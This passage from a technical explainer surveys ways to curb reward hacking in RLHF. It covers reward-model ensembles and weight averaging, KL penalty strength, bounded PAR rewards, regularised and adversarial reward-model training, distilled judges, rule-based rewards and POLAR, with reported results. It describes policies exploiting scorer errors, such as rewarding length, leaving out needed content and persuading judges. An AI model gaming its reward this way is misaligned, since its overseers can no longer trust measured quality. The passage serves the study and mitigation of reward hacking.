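Ensembling and weight averaging differ more when labels are wrong. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a scorer learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence is proportional to p in a large ensemble and to p² after weight averaging. A quirk learned in one run out of ten keeps 10% of its strength in an ensemble and 1% after weight averaging, while a feature learned in nine runs out of ten keeps 90% and 81%. In an experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the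 ensemble and was more accurate on new data.

If every run learns to reward length, weight averaging leaves that preference at full strength. Weight averaging also requires the models to share a base model, so LLaMA and Qwen scorers cannot be merged this way. Eisenstein and colleagues identified a shared base model as a source of shared errors.

Ramé and colleagues trained one summarisation policy with six averaged reward models and another with a single reward model. The first won 79.4% of comparisons between the two. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training pairs, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Averaging more models delayed the eventual fall in quality but did not prevent it.

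Developers can also save computation by sharing most of the network between scorers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three score heads on one model with 1.3 billion parameters gave about the same true reward as three complete models. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which separate LoRA adapters protected better against reward hacking than separate heads. This would be expected if protection depends on variety among the scorers, because scorers that differ only in their heads all receive the same hidden vector.

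### How strong the KL penalty should be

A KL penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the scorer's errors but does not correct them. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive how the harm depends on the penalty's coefficient, β. Under the best policy for a given penalty, an error of size e in an answer's score multiplies the odds of that answer relative to an accurately scored one by exp(e/β). The long wrong answer in the earlier table of six apple answers had an error of 2.3, which makes it about 10 times as likely relative to the others as it should be when β = 1, and about 10 billion times when β = 0.1.

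Suppose the starting policy gives those six answers equally often. The best policy for each value of β then has the following averages.

| β | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2.85 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.29 | 1.03 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, but quality peaks near β = 1 and ends below its starting value. A developer who could measure only the reward would choose the last row, which has the lowest quality.

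Developers can make the same calculation for a real policy before training it. They sample many responses from the starting policy, score them with the reward model and a more trusted measure, and weight each response by exp(r/β). In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward, though weak penalties required more. Scoring that many responses with a trusted measure is difficult. The estimate also describes an ideally trained policy. In their tests, best-of-n selection came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, but PPO and DPO fell well short.

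According to the same paper, as independently trained scorers are added to an ensemble, the resulting policy approaches the one that their long-run average score would produce, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of scorers. Reward hacking disappears in the limit if that average is accurate, but the policy still learns any bias the scorers share.

### Bounded rewards and early stopping

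A developer can also limit how much reward the policy can gain from any one response. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀))

where y₀ is a reference response, such as one from the starting policy. They call this Preference as Reward, or PAR, because under the Bradley–Terry model it is the probability that the policy's response beats the reference. The reward always lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two responses score about the same, which is usually where training begins.

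If the reference scores 1.0 and the policy produces an answer that scores 3.3, the reward is 0.91. An exploit that scores 8.3 raises the reward only to 0.999, whereas the raw score would rise by another 5 points. This saturation is useful because extremely high scores are the least trustworthy.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO, using several kinds of reward. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policy's responses on AlpacaEval with those of the starting policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won after one pass through the data, corrected for response length.

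| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0 |
| Score from weight-averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy and more than doubled the length of its answers. Clipping did not help, perhaps because its limits rise with the average score. In separate runs, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the score at a fixed value lowered the measured reward but improved the win rate.

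PAR also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Its reward levels off, unlike the raw score, and the win rate was still high around that point. A developer can therefore stop at the plateau and run fewer outside evaluations.

PAR cannot correct the reward model when it ranks two responses in the wrong order. If the short apple answer scores 2.6 and the long one 3.3, PAR converts these scores to rewards of 0.83 and 0.91, and the policy still learns to leave Jane out. Much of PAR's benefit seems to come from stabilising the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. The improvement was smaller with GRPO, a common algorithm that has no critic.

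### Regularised and adversarial training

The remedies so far are meant to limit the effects of the scorer's errors. Another approach is to train a scorer that makes fewer errors on unfamiliar responses.

Because a new score head's weights are random, the early training steps can damage useful features in the network beneath it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the base model's original output layer next to the score head and train both on the same hidden vectors:

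L = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

The text loss rewards the network for staying able to generate good responses. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on unfamiliar data and less overoptimisation, but their Generalizable Reward Models (GRM) were among the scorers misled by code comments and elaborate formatting in the tests described earlier. The text loss may also preserve the base model's values.

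Adversarial training instead searches for the scorer's mistakes and adds them to the training data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 with a DeBERTa-v3-large classifier that had to reject any story continuation in which somebody was injured. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes how contractors looked for passages with injuries that the classifier accepted, partly with a tool that suggested changes to the wording. After the classifier was trained on these passages, contractors took 44 minutes to find another one without the tool, up from 20, and 26 minutes with it, up from 13. The training did not worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

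Finding a failure had become twice as hard, but a person could still find one in under an hour. A reinforcement learning policy makes tens of thousands of attempts in a few hours. The task was also simpler than judging quality, since people can usually agree on whether a passage describes an injury.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated the search for poor responses that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write these responses, using signs of poor quality that include disagreement from a second reward model. The responses then become rejected examples in the next round of reward model training. Adv-RM found such responses even for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and policies trained against the retrained reward models were more stable. But because the search depends on disagreement,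 it will miss errors that both reward models make, as ensembles do.

### Generative judges and classifiers trained on their labels

A developer can also replace the classifier with a generative judge. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several general-purpose judges with small classifiers trained on a judge's output (distillation). The classifiers all started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and used 10,000 prompts from Skywork's data.

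Their method uses the judge, or teacher, for more than choosing a winner.

- **Small corrections.** The teacher edits a rejected response just enough to fix it. In the long apple answer it might change "÷ 2" to "÷ 3" and correct the result, leaving the tone and numbering alone. The scorer then cannot separate the two versions by style.
- **Score gaps.** The teacher rates both versions, and the loss (score gap − rating gap)² trains the classifier to match the size of the difference as well as its direction.
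- **Text generation.** The classifier keeps its original output layer and continues to learn from the teacher's own responses, much as in GRM.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and accuracy on two splits of RM-Bench, in per cent. On the Hard split, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.4 | 83.8 | 48.2 |
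| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters, as judge | 83.9 | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, as judge | 57.3 | 69.6 | 34.3 |
| Classifier trained only on Qwen3's choices | 71.8 | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| RM-Distiller with Qwen3 as teacher | 80.2 | 87.2 | 34.6 |
| RM-Distiller with Qwen3 and Skywork's labelled pairs | 84.5 | 89.5 | 40.5 |

The last classifier scored slightly higher than its much larger teacher on RewardBench. It also far outperformed its base model used as a judge, so distillation is a good use of a small network. But the distilled classifiers depended more on style than their teacher did. With simple choices as labels, accuracy on the Hard split was only 19.8%, compared with the teacher's 52.1%, and the full method closed less than half of that gap.

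The judges were also affected, with GPT-4o losing 36 points between the Easy and Hard splits and ending near chance. The judges tested are older general models, and the best judges of late 2026 would probably do better, at a higher price. More reasoning does not remove a policy's incentive to persuade the judge, and the four evaluators whose ratings rose while mathematical accuracy fell were also generative models.

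Zhou and colleagues say cost and delay are the main obstacles to using judges directly. A judge that wrote 300 tokens about each of the 61,000 responses in one of Yin and colleagues' training runs would generate about 18 million tokens, while a classifier would generate none.

### Rule-checked rewards

For a question with a known answer, a rule uses fewer resources than either alternative and is harder to exploit, but it ignores how the policy reached the result. A policy that wrongly divides the 12 apples by the 4 in the question would still get 3 and receive full marks. Zhong and colleagues describe such correct results from faulty reasoning as a known weakness of rewards based only on outcomes. Scoring each step separately could catch them, but step labels are expensive and the step scorer is also open to reward hacking.

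Rules also give no guidance when the policy always fails. Afrin and Shihab had a model with 1.5 billion parameters write programs for HumanEval, a standard coding test, and none of the programs passed. Every response would have earned a reward of zero, so a policy would have had nothing to learn from. A learned scorer could have ranked the attempts, though perhaps not reliably.

### The case for keeping scoring classifiers

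The strongest classifiers are not obviously less accurate than judges. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scorer reached 96.4% on RewardBench, while the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues stayed below 85%. Skywork's developers put far more work into preference data, and RewardBench has known shortcuts, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that writing out an assessment makes it more accurate. Open-ended conversation also has no rule that can replace a classifier, and the chat policy that Yin and colleagues trained with a classifier clearly outperformed the one they trained with a rule.

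Better pretraining may also improve scorers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first train a scorer called POLAR to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. This needs no human labels, so they can generate as much data as they want. They then fine-tune it on human rankings. In use, POLAR scores a response by how closely it matches a reference response that people consider good.

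The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR agreed with human preferences on science and engineering questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the strongest earlier scorers. On creative writing, it agreed 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9%. Training Llama-3.1-8B with POLAR's scores raised its average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, POLAR needs a reference response for every training prompt, and this reference may account for part of its advantage. For the apples question, the reference would supply the correct answer, which the long solution gets wrong. For a letter of condolence, it could lead the scorer to undervalue a better letter that takes a different approach.
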